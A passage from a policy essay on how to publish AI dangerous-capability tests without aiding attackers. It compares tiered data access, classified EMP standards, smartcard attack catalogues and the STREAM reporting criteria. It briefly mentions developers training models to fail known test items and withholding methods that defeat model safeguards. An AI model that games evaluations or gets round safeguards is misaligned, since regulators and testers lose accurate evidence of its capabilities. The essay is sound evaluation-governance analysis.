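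The NSABB reversed its position in March, after seeing revised papers and new confidential information. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. The majority no longer thought the papers would enable misuse in the near term, and feared that withholding them would damage international cooperation on influenza. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse directly. Both sides agreed on the "critical need" for a way to share sensitive research with selected readers.

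So the reversal does not show that restricted access is impossible. It resulted partly from a lower estimate of the danger and partly from administrative problems. Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details "and no agency was willing to take it on". At the Geneva meeting, 22 people had read the papers under supervision, but nobody had an organisation, a budget or agreed rules for doing the same with hundreds of laboratories.

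### A tiered-access system in 2025

The problem arose again at *Science* with a study of DNA-synthesis screening. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order encodes something dangerous, mostly by comparing it with known sequences. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues found that AI tools for protein design could rewrite proteins of concern so that the software missed them. The researchers worked with four DNA-synthesis companies to test and improve the software, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary of the work. They told the wider industry about the weakness only after an improved version was ready.

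*Science* rejected the study's first submission because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the work, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. Peer reviewers asked for some of the details that the researchers had held back. Wittmann said on a Microsoft podcast that the companies had a first fix for the software within two weeks, but that deciding what to publish took between a year and a half and nearly two years.

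The solution was to deposit the sensitive data with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead and a co-author of the study, explained on the podcast how the team sorted the material. For each piece of data they asked whether making it public would change the risk at all, compared with what someone could already do with free tools. Much of the material passed, and the paper contains a good deal that the 2024 preprint left out. The rest went into three tiers:

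- the rewritten protein sequences;
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the screening software caught;
- the computer code that produces such sequences.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how applicants for access give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to approve them. Successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. The rules also provide for releasing the data when the risk subsides and for transferring it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and administration permanently.

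Alexanian said most applicants with a recognisable institution and a reason for wanting the data should get it. Applicants without an institution can explain why they don't have one. The committee tells rejected applicants why it turned them down, so that they can respond.

In 2025, unlike in the influenza episode, an organisation (IBBIS) was willing to do the work and there was money to pay for it. The task was also easier because DNA-synthesis companies already had the improved software, so nobody's safety depended on sending out the details within weeks. There were few likely applicants, whereas the influenza findings mattered to surveillance laboratories in many countries. A capability test is closer to the 2025 case, because a known set of laboratories would use it and a standards project takes years anyway.

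Alexanian called the system a pilot, and the evidence for it is still limited. *Science* accepted it, and the same team used it again in July 2026. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) withheld their supplementary data as a potential information hazard and directed readers to IBBIS. This shows that authors and journals can work with tiered access, but not that the data will stay secret for twenty years or that outsiders can get enough of it to check the work.

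### Dividing the yeast test

The table below sorts the ten layers of the yeast test as if it covered a dangerous pathogen instead.

| Layer | Public body | Restricted annex |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker's general skills and resources | The step where such people usually fail |
| Capability measured | Finding out why a culture failed | The particular procedures covered |
| Rules for writing items | 25 items per fault group, one defensible cause each, two experts who agree | The names of the fault groups |
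| Items | A few harmless samples | All live and retired items |
| Scoring guide | The points available and how markers settle disagreements | Correct answers and graded examples |
| Elicitation | Tools, number of attempts, time limits, whether the model refuses | Prompts or techniques that defeat safeguards |
| Human baseline | Who took part, under what conditions, and their average | Scores on identifiable items |
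| Statistics | Everything | Nothing |
| Threshold | The score and the decision rule | Nothing |
| Result | The score, its margin of error and the verdict | Transcripts |

Alexanian's question about added risk is enough to decide most of these rows. The statistics would give an attacker nothing new, while correct answers and successful transcripts would add a great deal to what an attacker already has.

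The rules for writing items are the hardest part to assign to either the public standard or the restricted annex. The case for full publication relies on laboratories using these rules to write their own new questions. The IBBIS tiers, however, offer a reason to restrict them. The team put its code in the most sensitive tier because someone with the code can produce new sequences at will, and detailed rules for writing items could likewise help someone produce new problems and solutions. A reasonable compromise is to split the rules. The number of items and the checks on their quality can be public, while the annex holds details such as "temperature, contamination, lack of food, old yeast", which would be a checklist of common mistakes if the culture were a pathogen.

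Human baselines can also reveal sensitive information. An average score of 35 for novices is harmless, but if the standard showed that novices scored 80 on most items and 5 on one group of items, readers would learn where amateurs get stuck. The public part of the standard could still list scores for each item under random code numbers, without the item's wording or group, so that statisticians could look for faulty items.

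A complete, harmless test in the public part of the standard would also be useful. A laboratory could run the yeast version, show that it got the expected result for a known model, and only then apply for access to the annex. Biology has a precedent for this. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, tested AI design tools on safe proteins and offered the proteins and method as a general benchmark. They found that the tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it still worked and also escaped screening. Passing the yeast test would show that a laboratory can follow the method, but it wouldn't guarantee good judgement about a pathogen.

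Some testers may not need to read the annex. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at the MIT Media Lab, compares encrypted DNA orders with an encrypted database of hazardous sequences. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, this keeps customers' designs private and stops anyone from extracting the hazardous sequences from the database. An annex host could do something similar for multiple-choice or short-answer items by keeping the scoring guide on its own server and returning only the total score. The laboratory would still see the questions, and long written answers would need a human or AI marker with access to the guide.

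### Leaks

Each additional reader makes a leak of the annex more likely. If each reader independently has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking it, through malice, carelessness or a hacked computer, the chance of at least one leak among n readers over t years is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^(nt). Over five years, that is about 10% with 20 readers and 63% with 200. The 0.1% figure is invented, but the calculation shows how much the risk grows with the number of readers, and why a standards committee of 250 experts could not simply circulate the annex with its other drafts.

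Smartcard ratings also have this problem. If the attack in the example needed critical instead of restricted information about the card, it would score 28 points and the card would be rated moderate. If that information became public, the score would fall to 22 and the card would drop back to enhanced-basic. ENISA doesn't lower the grade when a developer shares information with authorised laboratories and certification bodies, because their protection of it was already checked when they were authorised. The ratings therefore depend on the quality of those checks.

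A smartcard leak also does damage for a limited time. ENISA notes that issuers normally replace a generation of cards every three to five years, and the next generation can include a defence against the leaked attack. Nobody can change human biology that quickly, so a biological annex would have to stay secret for much longer than the details of an attack on a bank card. The smartcard catalogue's long use also doesn't prove that it has never leaked, because outsiders would struggle to notice a leak.

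These differences favour a small annex. Cyber tests could put most of their content in the annex and rely on patches to limit the damage from a leak. For biological tests, the annex could hold the test items and the rules for writing them, while a single host keeps the scoring guide and transcripts under something like the critical+ grade. The Geneva objection, that an expert can work out what is missing, matters less here than it did for the influenza papers because many biological capability tests are about novices, who by definition can't fill the gaps.

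### An insiders' club

The people who write a confidential catalogue may have a stake in it. According to ENISA, the experts who compiled the smartcard examples came from chip and card vendors, operating-system providers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers. Companies whose products undergo the tests therefore helped to describe the attacks.

Giving smartcard vendors access to the attacks is largely an advantage, because they build better cards when they know them. AI developers could misuse the same kind of access by training a model to fail the test items, as they could with published ones. But developers run many of the tests themselves, so excluding them entirely would leave much of the current testing without a standard. They could use one set of items from the annex for their own testing, while an independent laboratory keeps another for the result that counts.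 Each developer's testers would have to keep their set away from the people who train the model.

Membership rules can make a closed group less exclusive. GlobalPlatform's PSA Certified attack catalogue is public, but its expert group on attacks holds confidential discussions. According to *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026), any member organisation from any country may join the group. Each can send at most two people, who need suitable expertise, a signed non-disclosure agreement and an encryption key. The limit of two reduces both the number of people with access and the influence of large companies. People outside the industry, such as academics or civil society groups, are still excluded unless they become members.

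### Small and foreign testers

A university group may not be able to afford an audited site and vetted staff. Applying the requirements for the most dangerous material to the whole annex would also shut out testers who only want to run the milder parts, so tiered requirements are fairer. Small laboratories could also avoid the cost of a secure site by reading the material under supervision at the host's premises. Giving reasons for a refusal and letting the applicant reply, as IBBIS does, would protect them from arbitrary decisions.

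Foreign testers are a harder problem, because a government may refuse to let even a competent laboratory in a rival country read about biological bottlenecks. The NSABB worried in 2012 that other countries would see the United States as withholding information with public health benefits. A US agency that held the annex for an international AI standard would invite the same complaint, particularly from Chinese developers whose models it tests. A host outside any one government, such as IBBIS, might be more acceptable, though governments could still forbid their experts to contribute. In the worst case, each bloc would keep its own annex under the same public standard. Laboratories in different blocs would then report in the same format but use different questions, so identical scores might not indicate the same capability.

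### Weak outside scrutiny

Fewer people can find mistakes in a restricted annex. People found the wrong answer keys in τ-bench and the inconsistent rating in the PSA catalogue because anyone could read them. Approved testers would catch some errors, but they might share the assumptions of the people who wrote the test.

The smartcard case suggests that scrutiny of the public part of a standard is valuable even when an annex is restricted. The points table for rating smartcard attacks is public, so O'Donoghue, who chairs the GlobalPlatform expert group, could criticise the method factor by factor without needing the confidential catalogue. The method gives points for the number of cards an attacker needs, which means little when the attack happens over the internet. It concentrates on physical attacks because smartcard software is simple, and it hardly considers attacks that combine several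 weaknesses. O'Donoghue says laboratories apply the method to products it was never intended for because few accepted alternatives exist. He also lists AI agents as a new issue for estimating how long an attack takes.

Errors in the annex itself need other remedies. Before approving a set of items, the host could pay specialists who didn't help write it to answer the items without seeing the guide, then publish how often they disagreed with the official answers. If they disagreed on 12 of 100 items, outsiders would know that a 10-point gap between two models might come from bad answer keys. The NSABB's 12-to-6 vote shows the risk of relying on a single verdict, since all 18 experts had full access to the same paper and a third of them reached the opposite conclusion about its danger. The host should publish the committee's vote and the minority's reasons, as the NSABB did, because announcing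 only the approval would hide that kind of division.

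## The case for a public standard that refers to a classified document

A standards body can also publish how to run a test and what counts as a pass, and refer readers to a classified document held by a government for anything that might help an attacker. For a pathogen version of the yeast test, the public standard would include the statistics, the time limits and the threshold of 70. It would also require laboratories to use "the items in document X", which only people with security clearance could open.

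The main advantage is that the standards body doesn't have to guard the secret. A government, unlike a non-profit host such as IBBIS, already has vetted staff, secure rooms and criminal penalties for leaks. For nuclear tests, secrecy laws may leave no alternative. But most academics, many small companies and nearly all foreigners can't get clearance.

US military engineers have worked this way for decades when they protect buildings against the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion.

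### A public standard with a secret threat

A nuclear weapon that explodes about 30 kilometres or more above the ground sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a very large area, even if the blast never reaches the ground. In July 1962 the United States tested a 1.4-megaton device 400 kilometres above the Pacific. Some streetlights failed in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, according to William Radasky, an engineer who worked on the civilian standards, in *Applying the IEC SC 77C Standards* (In Compliance).

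The Department of Energy's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Waveform Application Guide* (2023) divides the pulse into three parts. E1 lasts well under a microsecond and causes sharp surges in cables and circuits. E2 resembles the effect of nearby lightning. E3 lasts for seconds to minutes and drives slow currents through long power lines, which can overheat large transformers.

MIL-STD-188-125 sets out how to protect military communications sites. Its first part, the Department of Defense's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based C4I Facilities* (1998), covers permanent buildings and is public. It requires protection against the threat defined in MIL-STD-2169, which is classified Secret. The public standard lists MIL-STD-2169 among the documents that form part of the standard, which makes it a normative reference, and notes that contractors need the department's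 endorsement to get a copy.

The standard requires a continuous metal shield around a building, with separate protection for every door, pipe and cable that passes through it. To test the filter on a power cable, engineers inject a pulse of current outside the shield and measure how much gets through. For a commercial power line, the pulse reaches 2,500 amps in each wire within 20 billionths of a second, and no more than 10 amps may appear inside. The limit for data lines is 0.1 amps. Power lines must also survive two slower pulses without damage, one of 250 amps over a few milliseconds and one with a design target of 1,000 amps over 20 to 25 seconds.

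All of these numbers are public. The engineers who chose them presumably started from the classified threat and worked out what currents it would cause. An outsider can't easily reverse the calculation, because the published currents also depend on the cable's length, height and direction, and on the engineers' safety margin.

### What a reader without clearance can do

A civilian laboratory can use a good deal of the military standard. APELC, a maker of pulse generators, says it has supplied the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation for electricity companies, with equipment for injecting MIL-STD-188-125 pulses. Some tasks still require the secret document:

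| Task | Possible without clearance? |
|---|---|
| Design the metal shield and measure how well it works | Yes |
| Test the filters on power and data cables, and decide whether they pass | Yes |
| Set the test current for antennas and other equipment outside the shield | No |
| Check that the public test currents are high enough for the threat | No |

An antenna can't work inside a metal box, so it has to withstand the pulse more directly. Testers expose it to a harmless field and measure the current in its cables. They scale that current up to the MIL-STD-2169 threat, multiply by ten to allow for uncertainty, and inject the resulting current. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a field of 10 volts per metre causes a current of 0.02 amps. If the secret threat were 10,000 volts per metre, the scaled current would be 20 amps and the test current 200. Someone without clearance could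 take the first measurement, and a cleared colleague could do the rest.

Another way to publish a procedure without its sensitive values is to state them as percentages of a classified requirement. The US Army Test and Evaluation Command's *Test Operations Procedure (TOP) 01-2-620A High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Testing* (2015) calls for fields "from 25 percent to 160 percent" of the requirement in the classified MIL-STD-2169C. Readers learn how the test levels relate to the threat without learning the threat itself. This works only if nobody publishes the absolute field strength of the same test. The Army also prefers simulators that a defence agency has certified against the classified document, so people with access to it have checked the equipment. Testers label any failures according to the classification rules for the system under test, so a public procedure can still produce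 secret results.

The public standard cites MIL-STD-2169 without specifying an edition, so the Department of Defense can revise the classified document, which had reached version C by 2020, without rewriting the public one. That would suit AI tests, which need frequent revision. But outsiders may not notice when the requirements for passing have changed. The public figures can also become outdated, and the public text takes precedence if the two documents conflict. If the classified document were revised to require 3,000 amps while the public standard still required 2,500, a power filter that withstood only 2,500 would comply.

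### A pulse that anyone can buy

Electricity and telephone companies in many countries need to test their equipment against an electromagnetic pulse without access to US military secrets. The IEC began work on this in 1989 and gave it a separate subcommittee in 1992. Radasky says its standards for the pulse were "based on open publications". The main one, IEC 61000-2-9, was first published in 1996 and provides a public pulse to use in place of the classified one. The second edition, IEC's *Electromagnetic compatibility (EMC)* (2025), costs 295 Swiss francs.

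The standard E1 pulse is a short formula:

E(t) = 50 × 1.3 × (e^(−at) − e^(−bt)) kilovolts per metre

Here t is the time in seconds, a is 4 × 10⁷ per second and b is 6 × 10⁸ per second. The second exponential decays quickly, which produces the steep rise, while the first produces the slower fall. The field peaks at 50 kilovolts per metre after about 5 billionths of a second and stays above half its peak for about 23 billionths.

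This pulse is a composite curve that the IEC fitted to the pulses at three typical points on the ground, for explosions between 30 and 500 kilometres up, so no particular weapon has to produce it exactly. The new edition adds an annex on how the committee developed the standard pulses, so readers can judge its choices.

A stand-in has to match the shape of the pulse as well as its peak. A historical comparison in a 2021 US government memo includes a pulse that has the same 50-kilovolt peak as the IEC pulse but lasts eight times as long. It delivers 0.891 joules per square metre, compared with 0.114 for the IEC pulse. A component that fails from heating might survive the IEC pulse but not the longer one.

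Other IEC standards describe immunity tests, which use these pulses to check whether equipment keeps working. In a radiated test, a simulator surrounds the equipment with the field, while in a conducted test, a generator sends the expected surge down the equipment's cables. EPRI has tested parts of the electricity grid against the IEC's E1 pulse, which also appears in MIL-STD-461G, an unclassified US military standard.

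The 2021 memo recommends starting at a low level, such as 1 kilovolt per metre, and raising it until the equipment fails. The results are useful whatever the real threat turns out to be. If a relay first fails at 30 kilovolts per metre, anyone can see that it would survive 25 but not 50, and an official with clearance can compare the failure level with the classified figure.

### The dispute over the public values

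The EMP Commission, which the US Congress set up to study the threat, argued in *Assessing the Threat from Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP)* (2017) that classifying the military's E3 values was "much more damaging" to grid protection than releasing them would be helpful to adversaries. Russia already had excellent data from its own nuclear tests, while American utilities said that without an official figure they could neither design protection nor justify charging customers for it. The Commission was criticizing the Department of Defense's secrecy, not the IEC pulse.

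It then produced a public E3 figure of its own from two Soviet tests over Kazakhstan in 1962. The EMP Commission's *Recommended E3 HEMP Heave Electric Field Waveform for the Critical Infrastructures* (2017) covers heave, the part of E3 that arises when a heated patch of the upper atmosphere rises through the Earth's magnetic field. For a 300-kiloton explosion at 300 kilometres, the calculation has three steps:

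1. Convert the magnetic readings at the most distant of three sites into an electric field, with an assumption about how well the ground conducts. This gives 3.1 volts per kilometre.
2. Multiply by 21.33, because a computer simulation indicated that the field was that much stronger at the worst-placed point. This gives 66.
3. Multiply by 1.274, because heave is stronger nearer the magnetic equator, and the southern United States is nearer to it than Kazakhstan. This gives 85.

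The second step is the weak one. The highest field that the Commission calculated directly from a reading was 16.6 volts per kilometre, at the nearest site, so most of the final figure comes from the simulation. The Commission said that models of heave were imperfect and that measurements were the most believable evidence. Its report also gives two magnetic latitudes for the same explosion, 46.13 and 49.10 degrees. Readers can find these problems because the Commission published its working, but people without clearance can't check MIL-STD-2169 in the same way.

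EPRI had used about 35 volts per kilometre, from a Los Alamos National Laboratory model. *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (OTH Journal, 2019) pointed out that this was only 41% of the Commission's figure and accused EPRI of understating how many transformers an attack would damage.

The government released its own values in January 2021. In *Physical Characteristics of HEMP Waveform Benchmarks for Use in Assessing Susceptibilities*, the US energy secretary, Brouillette (2021), recommended test levels of twice the Department of Energy's estimate of the threat, to allow for errors in the models and unusually strong pulses.

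| Part of the pulse | Threat as the Department of Energy assesses it | Benchmark released in 2021 | EMP Commission's E3 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 25 kV/m | 50 kV/m | Not covered |
| E2 | 50 V/m | 100 V/m | Not covered |
| E3, blast | 40 V/km | 80 V/km | Not covered |
| E3, heave | 25 V/km | 50 V/km | 85 V/km |

The 80 in the third row describes a different effect from the Commission's 85, one that is strongest thousands of kilometres from the explosion, so their similarity is not evidence of agreement. For heave, the Commission's 85 is 1.7 times the benchmark and 3.4 times the assessed threat. Some of the gap comes from location, because the 85 applies to the far south of the country and the benchmark to a place at 40° north. Before its last step, the Commission's figure was 66, which is closer to the benchmark.

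For E1, the memo adopted the IEC pulse unchanged. This civilian stand-in had lasted 25 years, and officials with access to the classified values considered it suitable for testing power grids. Their choice doesn't prove that the pulse matches the classified values, because Brouillette attributed it to "interagency policy discussions" about uncertainty. The memo did not release the MIL-STD-2169C values, which the government would consider discussing with outsiders "when/if deemed appropriate".

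The released memo also lacked a map of how the E3 field varies from place to place, which a study of the grid needs. EPRI's *Updated Late-Time High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (E3 HEMP) Transformer Thermal Assessment* combined the government's pulse with a map from the EMP Commission. If a stand-in omits something testers need, they will have to supply it themselves, and two laboratories may do so differently.

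### What carries over to AI tests

People without clearance can use the military standard because it translates a secret electromagnetic field into published currents. AI testers have no equivalent conversion. If the 100 items are in the classified supplement, a laboratory without access can prepare its staff and software but can't run any of the test. An AI standard that only refers to a classified document therefore needs a public substitute more than the military standard did. That substitute could be the yeast test itself or one of the harmless proxy tasks some testers already use.

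A score on the stand-in is hard to interpret. An electric field has a unit, and the Army expects its instruments to measure it to within about 5%. If the real threat is half the published one, engineers can halve the expected currents, at least until a protective device switches on and changes the circuit. Test questions have no agreed unit of difficulty. Under NIST's log-odds model, an AI model that scores 72% on equally hard yeast items should score about 49% on classified items that are one unit harder on the log-odds scale, and about 26% on items that are two units harder. Someone who has seen only the yeast items can't tell how much harder the classified ones are. The calculation also assumes that yeast and pathogen items test the same ability, but a model may have been trained on far more text about one than the other.

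Cleared testers could reduce this uncertainty by running a range of models on both sets and publishing how well one score predicts the other. If every model that scored below 50 on the yeast test also fell well below the threshold on the classified items, regulators could use the yeast test as a screen and give the classified test only to models that scored 50 or higher. The cut-off of 50 would serve the same purpose as the factor of two in the 2021 benchmarks. Testers would need to check it regularly, because new models might have a different mix of skills.

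Testing until something fails is also worth copying. AI testers can't increase difficulty continuously, but they could write items at several levels of difficulty and report the score on each, so that a cleared official could compare the results with a secret threshold.

The EMP Commission's argument for release applies to only some parts of an AI test. Utilities need to know the field's strength to protect the grid, and knowing it doesn't help anyone build a nuclear weapon. Similar reasoning supports publishing an AI test's threshold and the general skills of the attacker it assumes, since developers need both to plan safeguards. The argument is much weaker for a scoring guide on a pathogen. The guide would instruct an attacker directly, and a small group, unlike Russia in 1962, may not already have the information.

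A classified AI supplement would also need far more upkeep. The physics of the pulse did not change in the 29 years between the IEC's two editions. If an agency revised its AI test items every few months, it would have to number each version and require laboratories to report which version they used. Otherwise nobody could tell which scores could be compared.

Governments can share classified standards with a few allies. For example, the Army accepts simulators that meet a four-party agreement, QSTAG 244, as an alternative to MIL-STD-2169C. SC 42 includes both China and the United States, so its members are unlikely to agree on one classified supplement. They could agree on a public stand-in, as the IEC's members did. Each government could then refer its own laboratories to its own secret tests, such as the classified cyber benchmark in the United States.

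## The case for standardising only how tests are reported

A less ambitious standard would specify only what laboratories must disclose about a test. Each laboratory would still choose its own threat model, items and threshold. For the yeast test, a laboratory that published a score of 72 would have to state how many items it used, who wrote the scoring guide, which tools the model had and how human experts scored. The 100 items would not appear in the standard or in any annex.

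If the standard covered only how tests are reported, the standards body would have no secrets to guard. The standard would also go out of date slowly, because laboratories could replace their test items every few months without changing what they report. Governments that would never exchange classified test items could still adopt the same reporting rules.

### The 28 criteria of STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard of this kind for chemical and biological question sets. It applies to model reports, the documents that developers publish about a new model's safety testing. One precedent is medicine's CONSORT guidelines, which set out what researchers should report about a clinical trial. Machine-learning conferences have widely adopted similar checklists since 2019.

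STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What the report has to cover | In the yeast test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model, which scores would indicate danger or safety, a sample item | Home bakers who give up on a failed culture; a score below 35 suggests little danger |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number and type of items, origin of the scoring guide, who or what graded the answers | 100 written answers, marked by microbiologists |
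| Elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and limits | A version that does not refuse, with web search and one attempt per item |
| Model performance | 3 | Score, uncertainty, number of runs, results under other conditions | 72, with an interval from 63 to 81; 60 without web search |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did and under what conditions, or why there is no human baseline | Microbiologists average 70 in three hours |
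| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, a forecast, time for review, disagreements | The model crosses the threshold under the cautious rule |

A test with one grading method and one type of baseline would not need all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. The yeast test has human graders and a human baseline, so three criteria for automated grading and two for tests without a human baseline do not apply, which leaves 23.

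For each criterion, a report gets one point if it meets the full requirement, half a point if it meets only the minimum, and otherwise nothing. For example, the yeast report would get half a point for giving its 95% interval and the full point if it also stated the number of runs. The information has to be in the model report itself, so a report gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in a separate paper about the test.

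The interpretation group also covers what results would have led to a different conclusion and whether the developer registered this in advance. A laboratory that had committed to the cautious rule couldn't quietly switch to the lenient one after seeing a score of 72.

The team revised its drafts after feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies, adapting or removing criteria that reviewers considered sensitive. Five people then used a near-final version to grade two real model reports, to check whether different readers would reach similar conclusions. The team clarified the wording in response. In its account of this check, the team gives no figure for how often the graders agreed, although STREAM asks developers for one when people grade a test.

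STREAM does not fully cover uplift studies or red teaming, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cyber tests. It also grades only the report, so a laboratory that tested a model with ten easy questions could get full marks by describing them honestly. Readers would have to notice for themselves that the test was poor.

### Redacted items and attestation

STREAM asks for at least one sample item and answer from each test, but developers may black out the sensitive parts. An invented example in the paper hides the organism and the procedures but shows that the main part of the answer has four steps and takes about 600 words, and that the item is of medium difficulty. A redacted yeast item might read: "A culture of [organism] in [medium] at [temperature] shows no activity after an hour. What went wrong?" Readers would learn that the item tests diagnosis, but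 not which fault it involves. For full credit, the report must also state whether the sample is typical of the test, and readers have to trust the developer on that.

Some details are too sensitive even for a redacted version, such as methods for defeating a model's safeguards. For these, STREAM allows attestation, in which the developer gives the details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that party in the model report. The developer then loses no points for keeping the details private. It may use attestation for any information that it reasonably believes would be harmful to publish.

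Attestation needs far fewer readers than a restricted annex. If each reader has a 0.1% chance of leaking the material each year, the invented figure used earlier for the annex, the chance of a leak over five years is about 1% with two readers and 10% with 20. But the other testers never see the withheld details, so they can't use them to make their tests more alike.

### How three model reports scored

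*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) grades the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro using version 1 of STREAM, which was still the latest version in October 2025.

The reports left out a great deal. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one laboratory-protocol test, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. The best result for any test in the Claude report was 11 of 23, and in the Gemini report 5 of 19. Between them, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the overall count, so developers could improve a good deal by copying each other. For instance, the Gemini report gave confidence intervals for a virology test, which the other two did not, but omitted the human scores that they included.

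The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' results, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and scored about the same on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took the virology test in a harder format than the model did.

None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria, which included giving a sample item, describing elicitation in detail and stating what would have changed the conclusion. Developers may have left out sample items for security reasons, and elicitation details for security or commercial reasons. The graders would have accepted an attestation in place of sensitive details, but no report met these criteria that way. All three reports came out before STREAM, so their developers couldn't have known that an attestation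 would count.

The grades are also partly a matter of opinion. All three graders had helped to write STREAM, and they said some subjective judgement was unavoidable. For most tests, two of them graded separately before all three discussed the results, and they settled a few disagreements by majority vote. They also invited the companies to object. They had deliberately chosen developers with comparatively detailed reports, so the industry as a whole was probably less open in spring 2025 than these scores suggest.

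### Shared terms from NIST

STREAM tells developers which questions to answer, but two developers may still use different words for the same kind of test. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1, offers a common vocabulary. One appendix classifies tests by five characteristics:

| Characteristic | Options | Yeast test, used in place of a pathogen test |
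|---|---|---|
| Environment | Questions; questions with tools; a computer system; conversation with people; physical work; a simulation | Questions with tools |
| Grading | Fixed answers; judgement against written criteria; a measured effect on the environment | Judgement against written criteria |
| Model's role | Acting alone; helping a person | Acting alone |
| Conclusion | Absolute performance on a realistic task; performance relative to people or another model | Relative to microbiologists |
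| Relationship to misuse | Close match; safe substitute; one step of the misuse; similar skills; an easier task | Similar skills |

A laboratory could publish all five labels without helping an attacker. The label in the last row most affects what a score means. If a test is easier than the real misuse, a model that fails it probably lacks the dangerous capability, but passing it is only weak evidence that the model has that capability. NIST notes that easy tests are often of limited use in chemistry and biology, because the best models already match human experts on them.

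The appendix on chemical and biological misuse suggests what to disclose about each kind of test. For uplift studies, it recommends reporting how the researchers chose the sample size and the participants, how much time they allowed, and how they stopped the groups from sharing information. It also sorts the results of risk assessments by audience. Developers could publish their general method, broad categories of attacker and the way they assembled their expert panels. Detailed scenarios, risk estimates for particular scenarios and information about specific pathogens may be suitable only for a limited group.

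NIST also warns that pieces of information may be harmful when combined. For example, one report on a pathogen test might name the subject of item group C, and a later one might show that novices do badly on that group. A reporting standard increases this risk because testers who follow it report many details about every test, so somebody has to check each new report against the earlier ones.

NIST leans further towards openness on cyber misuse. It suggests that developers publish their full risk analysis where possible, so that security experts can challenge the assumptions. In one of its examples, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time, a figure that outsiders can dispute only if the developer publishes it. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so the attacker can attempt 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many, which adds 25% to the baseline risk. The true increase could be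 lower if the extra targets are harder to break into, or higher if the time saved attracts more attackers.

NIST released this second draft after more than 70 experts commented on the first. It does not appear to have finalised the draft. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), a trade article updated in March 2026, still called it a draft more than a year after NIST released it.

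### A working group with Chinese and Western testers

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and Concordia AI have convened a group to make biological test results easier to compare across borders. According to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, the group's participants come from organisations that develop or run such tests in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. They attend by invitation, and nobody may attribute remarks to them or their employers.

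Participants may discuss only information that is already lawfully public, and their analysis must stay "high-level and non-operational". They must not share exact prompts, methods for defeating safeguards, unpublished test items or laboratory troubleshooting advice. They also can't share restricted material by removing the names from it. These rules probably make it easier for American and Chinese organisations to take part, because nobody should be asked for trade secrets or sensitive biological data.

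The group plans four initial products:

- a research agenda that sets priorities for improving tests;
- a classification of biological tests, with common terms;
- a template for reporting results;
- an exercise in which participants use the same test result to make decisions about safeguards and release.

The exercise could reveal disagreements that a reporting template would not show. If every participant received the yeast model's score of 72, with its interval of 63 to 81, some might call for more safeguards and others might approve release. The next step would be to find out whether they had interpreted the evidence differently, assumed different attackers or applied different decision rules.

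The group does not publish its membership list, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies that will use the template also helped write it. Its guidance will be voluntary, and it won't certify tests or audit companies.

### What complete reports cannot establish

The main weakness of this position, which the working group concedes, is that good reporting "cannot establish that two methods measure the same construct", as NTI puts it. A construct is the underlying ability that a test is supposed to measure. Good reporting can still reveal that two laboratories tested different versions of a model or used different procedures.

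Suppose two laboratories each write 100 yeast items and report them perfectly. Both use written answers, two expert reviewers and the same web access. The first laboratory's items mostly test recall of facts about temperature, while the second's test reasoning from several conflicting symptoms. A model with good recall but weak reasoning might score 72 on the first set and 50 on the second. If each laboratory publishes only one redacted sample item, readers may not be able to tell why.

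The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, is a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to choose one correct answer per question. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires finding every correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that o3 then scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, so a careful reader could have known not to compare the two sets of scores directly. But more detailed reporting would not have revealed the 9-point gap between the models, which appeared only when SecureBio ran the test in the other format.

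The working group wants to identify cases like this and specify what further study they need. Its rules prevent participants from exchanging the unpublished items and data that many such studies would require, but it may outline study designs for organisations to carry out independently. A third party could run the same models on two laboratories' secret tests, which would allow the statistical comparison without publishing either test. A reporting standard could require laboratories to state whether anyone has done this. Without such a study, the standard should include a warning against treating equal scores as equal capability.

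### An attester that depends on the developer

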